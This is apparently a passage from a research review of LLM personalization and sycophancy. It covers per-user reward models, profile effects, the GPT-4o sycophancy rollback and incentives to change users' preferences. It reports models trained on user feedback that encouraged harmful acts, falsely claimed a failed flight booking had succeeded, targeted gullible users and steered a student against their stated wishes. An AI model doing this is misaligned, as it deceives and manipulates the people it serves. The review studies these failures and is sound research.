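Agreement is lower on some other tasks. In *Evaluating the Hidden Costs of Personalization in Large Language Models* (2026), six people checked a judge's decisions about faults such as irrelevant personalization and agreed with 71% to 97% of them, depending on the person and the fault. *From Feelings to Metrics* (2026) reports 88% agreement about whether an answer's tone and style suit a user, but only 52% about whether the answer fits the way the user works.

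*Re-Centering Humans in LLM Personalization* (2026) tested whether people find personalized answers better. Zhang, Liu and August started with real users' conversations and had people select facts about each user that were relevant to a new prompt. Five language models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, then wrote answers with and without these facts. Three paid annotators compared the answers on a scale from 1 to 5, where 3 meant no preference and higher numbers favored the personalized answer.

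The annotators rated 54.6% of the personalized answers no better than the generic ones. Their average rating was 3.18, while the five models acting as judges averaged 3.41 to 4.02. The judges' ratings correlated weakly with the human average, at 0.11 to 0.38.

That correlation is weak partly because the annotators' own ratings correlated at only 0.33 with one another, so even a good judge could not have matched them closely. Their disagreement is a weaker explanation for the judges' higher average ratings. Some of the open models gave higher ratings to answers that mentioned a fact about the user, with openings such as "Given your interest in machine learning", while the annotators rated answers almost equally with or without such mentions. Models that wrote these phrases more often also tended to reward them more.

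Using several models as judges may not solve the problem, because they can agree on a judgment that most people would reject. When Zhang, Liu and August asked which facts about a user should affect an answer, people selected about 20% of the facts and models selected 40% to 60%. On a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement, agreement was 0.60 among the models but only 0.30 between models and people.

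The annotators and graduate students were judging for strangers, so their ratings show what other people think would suit a user, which may differ from what the user wants. PRISM-X is more informative about what users want because it asked them directly, and in that study GPT-4o often failed to identify a participant's favorite model. A judge can check whether an answer is as brief as the user asked, but it is much less reliable at deciding whether a user who gave no instructions would have wanted a brief answer.

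### Why some tests find a benefit

On PRISM, the same kind of comparison has produced small gains, small losses and no difference:

| Method | Personalized | Pooled |
|---|---|---|
| PLUS, known users | 62.9% | 59.8% |
| PLUS, new users | 59.7% | 62.9% |
| P-GenRM, one score per answer | 65.3% | 63.3% |
| Meta Reward Modeling, new users | 64.9% | 64.2% |
| SynthesizeMe with a trained reward model | 63.4% | 63.5% |
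| PReF, rerun by Rezk and colleagues | 62.7% | 64.5% |

The rows use different base models and different parts of PRISM, so only the two figures within a row are comparable. No difference within a row is much larger than three points, whereas planted preferences produced gains of 30 points or more.

The most obvious explanation is that researchers plant preferences that are strong, consistent and easy for the method to represent. This may also explain why the TL;DR results vary. Dong and colleagues used five annotators who mostly agreed, and personalization added little. Rezk and colleagues describe the preferences in their version as simple and binary, and LoRe, with two components, beat the pooled model there by nine points. The strength of the pooled model also matters, since a better one reduced LoRe's lead to less than a point in Cai and colleagues' rerun on TL;DR.

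A shortage of data does not fully explain these results. PRISM participants made few choices, but the Community Alignment users in the RBD experiment made many more, and their individual weights still added nothing. A method that reads the text of past choices might find patterns that a weighted sum of fixed embeddings cannot. P-GenRM reads past choices and has one of the larger gains in the table, but it also differs from the pooled model in its reasoning and training, so the gain may not come from reading those choices.

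PRISM also makes the pooled model unusually hard to beat, because participants wrote their own prompts and the model can infer some of their preferences from them. A null result on PRISM therefore shows only that a user's past choices add little to what the prompt reveals, not that people want the same things. Testing only on Community Alignment's shared prompts would remove the pooled model's advantage.

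The evidence is somewhat more positive when people judge answers written for them. PRISM-X participants slightly preferred the model fitted to them. PReF's volunteers also preferred the answers adapted to them, but they never saw answers fitted to anyone else.

A stronger experiment would show each user three unlabeled answers, one fitted to them, one fitted to another user and one from a pooled model. It would repeat some comparisons a few weeks later to measure how consistent each user's choices are. If users preferred their own version to the other user's about as reliably as they repeated their own choices, the method would be close to the best possible result. If they had no preference between the two, any advantage over the pooled model would have come from something other than fitting to the individual user.

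## Personalization and unwarranted agreement

Users may prefer personalized answers simply because those answers agree with them. Agreement is often right, but it becomes sycophancy when the model endorses a claim or conduct that it should correct or qualify. Tolety, Mika and colleagues, in *Personalization Methods Should Address Sycophancy Risks to Improve LLM Alignment*, argue that maximizing personalization with current feedback methods "will almost inevitably induce sycophantic behavior". Because people tend to approve of answers that confirm what they already think, a reward fitted to one person's approval will score flattery of that person highly, and tuning will produce more of it. By the same reasoning, a reward pooled across thousands of raters should be safer, since one person's wish to be agreed with has little effect on it.

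This argument concerns per-user rewards, but most of the experiments test user profiles placed in the prompt. A per-user reward changes which answers the policy learns to give or which ones the system selects. A profile only adds information about the user to the model's input, and the model may have been tuned on a pooled reward. If adding a profile increases flattery, that is therefore not evidence that a per-user reward would also increase it.

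### What pooling cancels

Pooling raters' judgments cancels opposing preferences for particular opinions. If half the raters want to hear that a tax cut would help the economy and half want to hear that it wouldn't, a pooled reward model favors neither answer. But if both halves want agreement with whatever they have just said, pooling preserves that shared preference. Their prompts usually reveal what they think, so the reward model can learn to favor agreement with whoever is asking. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, point out that this bias can appear in prompts on both sides of the same issue.

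Pooling users' preferences into one reward model protects them from unwarranted agreement only if most of them prefer correction. Suppose a user states a false belief. For 20% of users, an answer that agrees earns 1 point more reward than an answer that corrects them, and for the other 80% it earns 1 point less. The agreeing answer wins 36% of comparisons, so its pooled reward is 0.57 points below that of the correction. With a KL penalty weight of 0.1 and a starting model that gives both answers equally often, the tuned policy agrees 0.3% of the time. With per-user rewards, it almost always agrees with the 20% who prefer agreement.

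If the shares are reversed, the pooled policy agrees with everyone 99.7% of the time. Per-user rewards would reduce flattery in this case, because the 20% who want correction would get it. Whether personalization increases flattery therefore depends on how many people want agreement with their false beliefs, and how strongly they want it.

A per-user reward can also favor opinions the user hasn't mentioned. If someone's past choices reveal their politics, their reward model could favor answers with the same slant even when they ask a neutral question. A pooled reward model could infer their politics only from the prompt.

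### How strongly people prefer agreement

The Meta study *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) measured the preference for agreement in three datasets. To separate warranted from unwarranted agreement, it used a language model to judge both the user's claim and the answer. The judge labels each claim as valid, partially valid, invalid, unsupported, contested, value-based or unverifiable, then places the answer on a seven-step scale from strong challenge to explicit validation. An answer counts as inappropriate agreement only if it fails to challenge a claim that warrants correction, such as a wrong calculation. The judge matched the majority human label on 92% of 299 examples and expert labels on 93% of another 99.

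The table shows how often the answer people preferred was more, equally or less agreeable than the alternative. The margin is the difference between "more" and "less", in percentage points.

| Dataset | More | Equally | Less | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 35.5% | 39.6% | 24.9% | +10.6 |
| Chatbot Arena | 28.4% | 51.8% | 19.8% | +8.6 |
| Community Alignment | 15.8% | 69.8% | 14.3% | +1.5 |

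These preferences are modest and partly justified. When users made valid factual claims, the margins were 14.5 points in HH-RLHF, 14.2 in Chatbot Arena and 4.1 in Community Alignment. When users made invalid claims about moral or personal matters, the margins were 23.4 points in Chatbot Arena, 3.4 in HH-RLHF and −2.3 in Community Alignment. A reward model trained on Chatbot Arena votes could therefore learn to side with someone who is in the wrong in a quarrel. Bhattacharjee and colleagues add that even data full of valid claims might teach a model that agreement in general is rewarded.

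These margins are averages over all raters, so they don't show how much individuals differ in their preference for agreement, and the pooling argument depends on that difference. In the Community Alignment data that Eldagla and colleagues studied, individual weights predicted choices no better than shared ones. If a preference for agreement is similarly hard to detect in a person's choices, a per-user reward would mostly reflect whatever preference the raters share.

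How developers collect the choices may matter as much as whether they pool them. Shapira and colleagues suggest that raters who share a user's mistaken belief may favor answers that agree with it. If so, the bias should be strongest when the person who wrote the prompt also judges the answers, as happens whenever a system learns from a user's own conversations. Shapira and colleagues present this as a conjecture and did not test it. The large Chatbot Arena margin is consistent with it, since people there vote on answers to their own questions, but the three datasets differ in many other ways. Some pooled data also comes from people judging answers to their own prompts, so this risk is not unique to per-user rewards.

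### When tuning magnifies a small bias

Shapira and colleagues derive the condition under which tuning increases agreement with false beliefs. Suppose the starting model agrees with a user's false belief in a share $a$ of its answers. Let $M_{\text{agree}}$ be the average of $\exp(r/\beta)$ over its agreeing answers and $M_{\text{correct}}$ the average over its correcting ones, where $\beta$ is the penalty weight. The exact solution for a tuned policy then gives

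$$\text{odds of agreeing after tuning} = \frac{a}{1-a} \times \frac{M_{\text{agree}}}{M_{\text{correct}}}.$$

Agreement increases exactly when $M_{\text{agree}}$ is larger than $M_{\text{correct}}$. When tuning is weak (large $\beta$), this amounts to agreeing answers having a higher average reward than correct ones. A few answers with very high rewards can decide the outcome when tuning is strong.

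For example, suppose the model agrees 20% of the time before tuning and every correcting answer scores 0. Of the agreeing answers, 95% score −1 and 5% score 1, perhaps because they are unusually warm and well written. Correcting answers score much higher on average. But with $\beta=0.1$, the ratio of $M_{\text{agree}}$ to $M_{\text{correct}}$ is about 1,100, and the tuned policy agrees more than 99% of the time. With $\beta=10$ and the same rewards, it agrees slightly less than 20% of the time.

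If the Bradley–Terry model fits the raters' choices, the learned reward favors agreement on average when the raters' average log-odds of choosing an agreeing answer over a correcting one are positive. The learned reward can favor correction on average even if raters are more likely to choose the agreeing answer in most comparisons. For example, if they have a 55% chance of choosing it in nine comparisons out of ten but only a 5% chance in the tenth, the average log-odds are −0.11.

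Shapira and colleagues tested how often publicly available reward models favor agreement, using factual questions in which the user suggested a wrong answer or disputed a correct one. They generated 64 agreeing and 64 correcting answers to each question and scored them with the reward models. The agreeing answers had the higher average score on roughly 30% to 40% of the questions. As the number of candidates grew, best-of-N selection increased agreement on those questions and reduced it on the rest. These were pooled reward models, so pooling had not removed the bias toward agreement on those questions.

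The same derivation applies to a per-user reward if $r_u$ replaces $r$, although Shapira and colleagues do not discuss that case. Tuning would then increase flattery for users whose fitted reward favors agreement and reduce it for those whose reward favors correction. A reward fitted to a few choices could misclassify a user, especially if none of those choices involved a false belief. For example, someone who picked friendly answers to cooking questions might get a reward that also favors friendly answers to a mistaken claim.

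An experiment by Bhattacharjee and colleagues shows how rewarding a pleasant quality can also reward agreement. They chose 20 values, such as supportiveness and social harmony, that seemed likely to make a language-model judge favor sycophantic answers. Anthropic's Claude Opus wrote scoring criteria for each value without any mention of sycophancy, yet its criteria for supportiveness penalized answers that "challenge the user's position". For each value, they then trained Llama 3.2 3B with reinforcement learning, once with criteria that emphasized the value and once with criteria that favored its opposite.

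After 1,000 steps, the rate of inappropriate agreement averaged 39.9% with the emphasized values and 36.9% with their opposites, compared with 37.9% under neutral criteria. Each of the 20 emphasized values produced a higher rate than its opposite, and the difference was largest for supportiveness, at 6 points. With 20 values picked at random, some differences were positive and others negative. The result is relevant to methods such as P-GenRM, which generate scoring criteria for each user. If a user asks for a supportive assistant, the criteria may penalize correcting the user, even though the user never asked for that. But every rubric in the experiment applied to all prompts, so the experiment didn't test criteria fitted to individuals.

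No known study directly tests whether per-user reward models make policies more sycophantic. Dong and colleagues found that fitting reward models to individuals can lower the models' safety scores, but they did not measure sycophancy. A direct test would learn pooled and per-user rewards from the same choices, tune separate policies to the pooled reward, the user's own reward and another user's reward, and compare how often each policy endorses false claims.

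### The GPT-4o rollback

Approval pooled across users can also produce flattery, as OpenAI's experience with GPT-4o shows. The company finished releasing an update to the model on April 25, 2025, and began withdrawing it three days later. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged them toward impulsive actions.

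The update added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of ChatGPT's answers. OpenAI says that user feedback can favor agreeable answers, and it believes that the new signal and other changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. Since the company released a single updated model to everyone, the new signal combined many users' approval and was not fitted to any one of them. The primary reward signal had limited flattery before the update, not the pooling of users' ratings.

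The account doesn't isolate the effect of the ratings, since the update also changed how the model used memory and newer data. OpenAI calls its explanation an early assessment. The company says memory made sycophancy worse in some cases, but says it has no evidence of a broad effect.

Before OpenAI released the update, a small group of users who tried it seemed to like it, and the standard test results looked good. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but the company had no test for sycophancy and released the update anyway. The same checks would have missed the problem in a personalized system, and so would a developer who judges a per-user model by whether its users prefer it.

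### Adding a profile to the prompt

Bhattacharjee and colleagues built SycoDrift, a set of 3,298 messages that invite inappropriate agreement. Each message is written for one of 953 artificial people and contains a claim whose validity the researchers labeled in advance. They sent the messages to 14 models, with and without a one-paragraph profile of the person.

Placing the matching profile directly before the message raised the rate of inappropriate agreement by an average of 6.97 percentage points. The rate rose for every model, by between 0.3 points (Claude 4.6 Opus) and 21.4 points (GPT-4o Mini). Without a profile, the models' rates ranged from 0.18% to 47.88%. A profile of a different person made little difference, so the increase did not come from the mere presence of a profile.

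The profile had a smaller effect when other text separated it from the message. After about 32,000 tokens of unrelated science, mathematics and coding questions, it added 3.87 points instead of 6.97. Earlier conversation about a person raised the rate by 1.70 to 2.55 points without a profile, even when the conversation belonged to someone else. The unrelated questions alone lowered it by 1.45 points. Personal conversation may therefore make a model more agreeable in general, apart from any effect of knowing the particular user.

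The user's message seems to matter more than the profile. Without any profile, the rate was 34.2% when the message signaled that the user was closed to disagreement and 14.0% when it signaled openness, so a model can respond to a wish for agreement even with no stored information. The profile's effect was about the same on high-stakes claims (6.99 points) as on medium-stakes ones (6.94 points).

All of this evidence comes from synthetic people and from messages designed to provoke sycophancy. The messages were also written for the people in the profiles, so the profiles are probably more relevant to them than most stored notes would be. The 7 points measure how sensitive models are to such information, and ordinary users may see a smaller effect.

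Jain, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*, collected real conversations from 38 US college students, who used a chatbot based on GPT 4.1 Mini for two weeks and asked an average of 90 questions each. They then asked five models for advice on ten personal conflicts adapted from a Reddit forum, where readers had judged the person asking to be in the wrong. The models answered with no context, with a student's full conversation history, or with a memory profile extracted from that history. An answer counted as sycophantic if it did not suggest that the person had done anything wrong.

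| Model | Rate with no context | Change with conversation history | Change with memory profile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30% | +12 points | +45 points |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 36% | +2 points | +33 points |
| GPT 4.1 Mini | 73% | +4 points | +16 points |
| Llama 4 Scout | 61% | +25 points | Not significant |
| GPT 5.1 | 41% | Not significant | Not significant |

The profiles had the largest effects, but personal information may not fully explain them. The prompt that supplied the profile also told the model to personalize its answer, while the conversation history had no such instruction. Jain and colleagues also tried unrelated synthetic conversations of the same length, which contained nothing about the student. These conversations raised the rate by 5 points for GPT 4.1 Mini, 9 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 15 for Llama 4 Scout. Llama's figures are the least reliable, because the researchers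 had to exclude many contexts that made it produce nonsense.

In a second test, the students rated how closely explanations of US policy reflected their own political views. Conversation history made no significant difference on average. When the model could infer a student's views accurately, though, its explanations moved closer to them. The shift was about a quarter to half a point on a four-point scale for students whose views it described very accurately. Reflecting someone's views is not necessarily a fault, and these ratings don't separate helpful framing from distortion.

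### Advice and debate

Profiles do not always make models more compliant. In *Personalization Increases Affective Alignment but Has Role-Dependent Effects on Epistemic Independence*, Kelley and Riedl (2026) gave nine models invented personas that listed traits such as age, education and personality. A language model then compared each personalized answer with a generic one, judging changes in tone and substance separately. In these comparisons, a rate of 50% means the persona made no difference.

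When users asked for personal advice, the personalized answers were more emotionally validating in 66% of comparisons and more hedged in 70%, but more accepting of the user's framing of the problem in only 27%. The models often used the person's traits to suggest a different explanation of the problem. On cases from the same Reddit forum that Jain and colleagues used, the personas again softened the tone but did not change the models' verdicts on who was at fault.

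That last result seems to conflict with the large increases in the table above, but several differences between the two experiments could explain it. Jain and colleagues took their profiles from real conversations and told the models to personalize, whereas Kelley and Riedl gave no instructions for using the personas. Kelley and Riedl also recorded which of two answers blamed the user more, which could miss some cases where both answers assign some blame or neither does.

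In debates, a persona had the opposite effect to the one it had on advice. The models defended a position, and the user then said they strongly agreed or disagreed. Answers written with a persona were more open to the user's opinion in 70% of comparisons. For one model, Qwen3 235B, demographic details alone produced this effect, while neutral, impersonal text did not. Kelley and Riedl suggest that models act as advisors when giving advice and as peers in debates, and that personal information strengthens whichever role they have taken.

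Longer debates support this explanation less clearly. Qwen3 became more likely to abandon its position over ten rounds of objections, but knowing the opponent's persona did not significantly increase the rate unless the opponent also drew on personal experience in every objection. This changed the arguments too, so the model may have been responding to the testimony rather than to what it knew about the user. The debates were also about contestable policy issues, with positions assigned in advance, so changing position wasn't necessarily a mistake.

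### Needless use of personal facts

A system can also bring up personal information when the question doesn't call for it. *OP-Bench* (Hu, Long and colleagues, 2026) contains 1,700 test questions based on long dialogues involving 20 users. Some questions are unrelated to the user's interests, and others seem related but don't need a personal answer. A third kind contains a false statement connected to the user's profile or prompts the model to confirm a memory that doesn't exist. The benchmark also measures whether the model keeps bringing up the same personal facts across different questions.

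All the memory systems lowered the models' scores, by 26.2% to 61.1% compared with no memory. These overall drops somewhat exaggerate the problem, because a model that knows nothing about the user is unlikely to mention their hobbies when they are irrelevant. The scores on false statements are better evidence. GPT-4o-mini scored 81 out of 100 without memory and between 38 and 44 with it, where a higher score means more resistance to false statements.

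Systems that simply retrieve past messages did less damage than those that summarize the user or link events together. Hu and colleagues found that the memory systems returned stored facts even when none were relevant to the question. The models' attention weights, which control how much each part of the input affects the processing, were also more than twice as high per token for memories as for the question. This suggests that the memories distracted the models, but attention weights alone don't prove it. The result fits what Zhang, Liu and August found earlier, that models rate far more facts about a user as relevant than people do.

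### Withholding profiles and penalizing agreement

Bhattacharjee and colleagues suggest that a system could leave out the user's profile when a task calls for factual correction, but they did not test this. Kelley and Riedl report that personas did not systematically increase sycophancy on a standard test of factual knowledge, where models changed correct answers because the user objected, regardless of who the user was. Leaving out the profile may therefore help less than expected with simple factual questions.

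Many factual questions also depend on personal facts. Whether someone can safely take ibuprofen depends partly on their kidney function, so an assistant that ignores a note about kidney disease could give a dangerous answer. A selective system would keep the diagnosis and leave out a note that the user dislikes being contradicted. Sorting relevant facts from irrelevant ones is difficult. Hu and colleagues tried filtering and compressing retrieved memories, but this brought only limited improvement and often made useful personalization worse.

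A system could write one answer with the user's profile and one without, then check whether their claims differ. Jain and colleagues propose this kind of comparison to help models detect their own sycophancy. The answers could differ in tone, but if they disagreed about whether the user was wrong, the stored facts would need to justify the difference. This method roughly doubles the computation needed for an answer, and it can't catch flattery that also occurs without the profile.

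For reward models, Shapira and colleagues derive the smallest correction that stops tuning from increasing agreement with false beliefs. It subtracts a penalty from the reward of every answer that agrees with one:

$$\lambda = \max\!\big(0,\; \beta \ln (M_{\text{agree}}/M_{\text{correct}})\big).$$

In the example with rare high-scoring answers, the penalty is 0.70, and the tuned policy agrees 20% of the time, the same rate as before tuning. The correction doesn't reduce sycophancy that the starting model already had. It also requires reliably detecting agreement and identifying false beliefs. A policy under training may learn to exploit the detector's errors. Shapira and colleagues did not train a model with the correction. With per-user rewards, the penalty would have to vary between users, because their rewards favor agreement to different degrees.

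### Limits on what users may personalize

Developers could also set fixed limits, for instance by letting users choose the tone of an answer but not whether it endorses a false claim. This separation is hard to maintain because tone can change content, as in the reward-guided decoding example, where a preference for bluntness turned "Perhaps" into "No". Kelley and Riedl also warn that users may take a very sympathetic and hedged answer as agreement even when a careful reading would show otherwise.

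People also disagree about who should set the limits. In *The Benefits, Risks and Bounds of Personalising the Alignment*, Kirk, Vidgen and colleagues (2024) object that a few developers and researchers typically dictate how models should behave, which can leave some groups out. In their 2023 preprint, *Personalisation within bounds*, they propose that users personalize their models within limits set by organizations and by national or supranational bodies. This still gives technology companies a say, although the preprint criticizes them for prescribing inherently subjective values.

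After the GPT-4o episode, OpenAI kept most of the decision about limits for itself. In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, it promised users more control over ChatGPT's behavior where this is safe and feasible, and said it was exploring "democratic feedback" on the default settings. Tolety and colleagues note that personalization helps companies keep their customers. This gives companies a reason to tolerate flattery, which is one argument against letting them set the limits. Governments could bind every company at once, but they could also use that power to favor answers that suit them. Users who set their own limits could switch off the corrections they need.

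These parties could probably agree that an assistant should not confirm a wrong calculation. Value judgments are harder, and Tolety and colleagues ask whether siding with the user is sycophantic at all when a question has no true answer. If a user says their sister should have apologized first, someone has to decide whether agreeing is a failure. Jain and colleagues let the readers of a Reddit forum decide such cases, and Bhattacharjee and colleagues had a language model decide them using categories the researchers had defined.

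## Training on repeated interaction with the same user

A model can flatter a user within a single answer. When training covers many turns with the same person, an answer can also pay off later, through its effect on the rest of the conversation. Leaving out the penalty for moving away from the starting model, the objective for user $u$ becomes

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t=1}^{H} r_u(x_t,y_t)\Big],$$

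where $y_t$ is the answer at turn $t$, $x_t$ is the conversation up to that point, and the horizon $H$ is the number of turns that count. A tutor that first asks how a student likes to learn may score lower on that turn and higher on every later one. But the sum also rises if an early answer makes the student easier to please. Nothing in the formula separates learning about a user from changing the user.

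### Meta's reinforcement learning from user conversations

A system can learn from a returning user without a long horizon. *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction* (Jin, Xu and colleagues at Meta, 2025) trained Llama 3.1 8B on WildChat messages grouped by user. A language model reads each user's past messages and writes a persona, a list of up to five points about how that person likes an assistant to respond. In a sample of 5,000 users, 84.5% seemed to prefer a serious tone and 4.9% a casual one. Users split more evenly on length, with 49.9% favoring expansive answers and 36.0% concise ones.

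In one of the two methods, Llama generates 64 answers to a request with the persona in its prompt. Athene-RM-8B, an existing reward model, is also given the persona and scores each answer. The highest- and lowest-scoring answers form a preference pair, and DPO trains the policy on these pairs, again with the persona in the prompt. If the persona includes a liking for statistics, an answer that uses them should score higher. The reward model's parameters are the same for everyone, so its scores depend on the user only through the persona and the conversation.

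The other method uses complaints, in which the user asks for another attempt and indicates what to change, as in "i said 2000 + word". About 27% of WildChat messages are of this kind. Llama rewrites its answer accordingly, and the rewrite and the original become a preference pair. Jin and colleagues discard rewrites that the reward model scores below the original, along with other low-quality pairs. The overall score rose by 23.4 points with this filtering and by 2.5 without it. They had also replaced ChatGPT's answers in the data with new ones from Llama, so some complaints may not fit the answers they now follow.

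To test the policies, they held out the last five conversations of 100 users and had OpenAI's o3 compare each new answer with ChatGPT's original one. The table shows how often the new answer won when every policy had the persona in its prompt:

| Training | Fit to persona | Following instructions | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39.8% | 29.2% | 31.3% |
| Reward without persona | 54.2% | 42.8% | 48.4% |
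| Reward with persona | 62.3% | 44.7% | 52.5% |
| Rewrites after complaints | 62.5% | 44.5% | 54.9% |

The reward with the persona improved the overall result by 21 points, while a reward that ignored the persona improved it by 17. Including the persona added eight points on fit. However, the judge relied on a persona that a language model had inferred with the same instructions, so the test would miss any errors common to both. Ten people judged 50 turns each and preferred answers from the two methods to the original Llama model's about 73% and 74% of the time. That comparison doesn't show how much of the improvement came from personalization.

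Each preference pair concerns one answer, and the researchers fixed the conversations before training began, so training did not reward an answer for making the user easier to satisfy later. Jin and colleagues would like to run the method continuously, with a deployed model learning from its own conversations. The model's answers would then affect the messages that produce the next personas and preference pairs, but scoring each answer separately would still not reward planning for that effect.

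### A reward for learning about the user

In *Enhancing Personalized Multi-Turn Dialogue with Curiosity Reward*, Wan, Wu and colleagues (2025) train over whole conversations. The ordinary reward arrives only at the end, so it is hard to tell which early turns helped. This reward can also lead the policy to favor responses that suit the majority. They therefore add a reward at every turn for improving the system's estimate of the user.

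Each simulated user has a true type $u^*$, such as a preferred style of learning. After each turn, a separate language model reads the conversation and estimates the probability $p_t(u^*)$ of that type. The curiosity reward is the change in this probability:

$$p_{t+1}(u^*) - p_t(u^*).$$

If a question raises the probability from 0.5 to 0.9, it earns 0.4, which training multiplies by a weight of 9.

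Wan and colleagues cite a theorem that adding rewards of this general form leaves the best policy unchanged. They hypothesize that the added reward also makes this policy easier to learn, which the theorem does not guarantee. The theorem applies to discounted rewards in a conversation without a fixed end. In a conversation that does end, the undiscounted changes add up to the total improvement in the estimate, so the reward favors a policy that learns more about the user, even if the extra knowledge is useless.

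In an experiment, a teacher model taught simulated students who each had one of two learning styles. With the curiosity reward, the teacher learned to ask about the student's style in its first turn. Gemini 1.5 Pro compared its conversations with those of a teacher trained without the reward, and judged them better personalized in 75% of comparisons but higher in quality in only 40%. A version that rewarded changes in the logarithm of the probability won 74% of comparisons on personalization and 57.5% on quality. Training requires knowing each user's true type, which is easy with simulated students and much harder with real people.

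Small changes to the reward produced quite different behavior. When the reward at every turn was based on the estimate's current accuracy, the teacher prolonged its conversations. A teacher that stays at a probability of 0.9 receives the same reward on each further turn, but would receive none if the reward were based only on the change in accuracy.

Another version rewarded certainty, whether or not the estimate of the student's type was correct. Moving from 50/50 to 90/10 earned the same reward even if the 90% was on the wrong type. This teacher did best with students who liked hands-on activities and worst with those who liked stories. In one conversation, it insisted on a hands-on approach after the student had asked for stories. Wan and colleagues call this "controlling behavior", in which the teacher tries to make the student look like one type. They attribute it partly to an end-of-conversation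 reward that ignored students' preferences.

Rewarding accuracy prevents this when the true type cannot change, as with these simulated students. With real people, a developer might instead check the estimate against the person's later choices. A model could then earn a higher reward by making those choices more predictable.

### Whose preferences count when they change?

*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) models a person's reward function as dependent on a state $\theta_t$, which covers their preferences, beliefs and emotions at turn $t$. The system's actions can affect $\theta_{t+1}$, so a developer has to decide which state's reward function should score each turn.

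Suppose an assistant selects news for someone. Balanced news is worth 5 per turn to this user. Sensational news is worth 4, but after one turn it changes the user into someone who values it at 10. The changed user still values balanced news at 5. The best choice depends on whose preferences count:

| Preferences that score the news | Sensational | Balanced |
|---|---|---|
| Current preferences at each turn, over three turns | 4 + 10 + 10 = 24 | 15 |
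| Initial preferences, over three turns | 4 + 4 + 4 = 12 | 15 |
| Final preferences, over three turns | 10 + 10 + 10 = 30 | 15 |
| Preferences before the change, over one turn | 4 | 5 |

Scored by current preferences, sensational news loses one point on the first turn and gains five on each later turn, so it comes out ahead once the horizon reaches two turns. Carroll and colleagues prove a general version for a person who has two possible states and can change permanently from one to the other. If the person's long-run average reward after the change can exceed the best average available without it, changing them always scores higher over a long enough horizon.

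A short horizon removes the incentive in this example only if the score reflects the user's preferences before the change. If the user rates the news after reading it, their preferences have already changed and they give sensational news a 10 and balanced news a 5, so even a one-turn objective favors sensational news. Carroll and colleagues liken standard RLHF to scoring by final preferences, because raters judge answers after reading them.

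A short horizon can also hide the harm of influencing a user. Suppose balanced news is worth 5 each turn, while a clickbait story is worth 7 once but disappoints the user, who then values everything at 3. Clickbait scores higher over one turn, 7 to 5, but lower over three, 13 to 15. According to Carroll and colleagues, avoiding clickbait was one of YouTube's reasons for exploring longer horizons.

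If a developer fits a per-user reward model once and then optimizes against it over long conversations, the model keeps scoring responses by the user's initial preferences. This protects the reader in the news example, but someone who started out preferring sensational news would keep getting it. Carroll and colleagues describe a therapy chatbot with a personalized reward model for a user named Charlie. If Charlie endorses unhealthy patterns of thought when the developer fits the model, the chatbot may go on encouraging them, even if he would otherwise have come to question them. Refitting the model later may not help, since the chatbot's encouragement may have kept his preferences the same.

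Scoring by initial preferences can also favor changing the user. In an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man's greatest ambition is to be a poet, but he would dislike being one. An assistant that scores by his original ambition would push him to become a poet and remain one.

These examples show which policies the objectives favor, but not whether training would find them or how easily real people's preferences would change.

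### Simulated users who reward harmful answers

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) ran an early test of whether training leads a model to adopt harmful strategies, reported in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*. They started with Llama 3 8B, which its developers had already trained for safety, and used other language models to simulate users and their ratings. In each round, the Llama model talked with the simulated users, and training then made its behavior in the highest-rated conversations more likely and its behavior in the lowest-rated ones less likely.

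In the first experiments, the model could raise every user's ratings by harmful means. Within a few rounds, it encouraged users who wanted to take drugs or commit violence. When a flight-booking tool failed, it claimed the booking had succeeded. It also learned to leave out the risks when users were unsure whether to try something harmful, and to agree with extreme political views.

In conversations resembling therapy, they then made only some of the users susceptible. These users rewarded the model for encouraging harmful behavior, while the others rewarded it for sound advice. Even when only 2% of users were susceptible, the model learned to encourage harmful behavior in them and to respond appropriately to everyone else. The background information typically described susceptible users as gullible or too dependent on the chatbot, but the model also learned to target them without such explicit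 descriptions.

This result shows that pooled training can produce harmful behavior toward a minority if the policy can recognize its members. Each therapy conversation contained only one answer, so the result does not show that a model will change a user's preferences over time. The booking and advice conversations had two turns, so an early answer could affect a later rating. Williams and colleagues also tried up to ten turns, but training became unstable and harmful behavior did not increase much. They expect separate models for individual users to make the problem worse, but did not test such models.

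Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens (2026), in *Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL*, adapted three of these settings and trained 11 models with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters. Half of their simulated users were susceptible. They measured how much more harmful each model became toward susceptible users than toward others. This gap shrank with model size in the therapy setting (rank correlation −0.84) but grew with model size in the settings on risky choices (0.81) and politics (0.72).

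Eshuijs and colleagues attribute this reversal to features of the settings, including whether the prompt tells the model to act as a therapist and whether the model has to infer susceptibility from the user's writing. In the therapy setting, safe answers could also earn high ratings, for example through a better tone, and larger models tended to give such answers.

The training method may also explain part of the difference from the earlier results. Williams and colleagues selected the 10 best and 10 worst of 160 conversations, so a rare harmful answer could enter training if it scored well. Eshuijs and colleagues compared five answers to the same prompt, which mostly reinforces behavior the model already produces fairly often, so its earlier safety training offers some protection. Still, all their users were simulated, and a correlation across 11 fairly small models is weak evidence of how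 today's much larger ones would behave.

### What happens with real people

Real users' reactions can also teach a model undesirable habits. Han, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, trained a reward model to predict which answers from Meta's chatbot would receive a Love reaction (a heart emoji). They then tuned a Llama model using this reward together with rewards for helpfulness and safety. In a test with real users, Love reactions rose by 9.7% when the Love reward had a small weight and by 28% with a larger one.

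When Han and colleagues trained a model on users' reactions, its answers became more cheerful, but its helpfulness and safety scores fell. Users often leave a heart as they close a conversation, and with too much optimization the model began repeating phrases such as "Bye! Sending Love!" Han and colleagues pooled all users' reactions, so their results are evidence about training on user feedback in general. They did not measure whether the model changed users' preferences.

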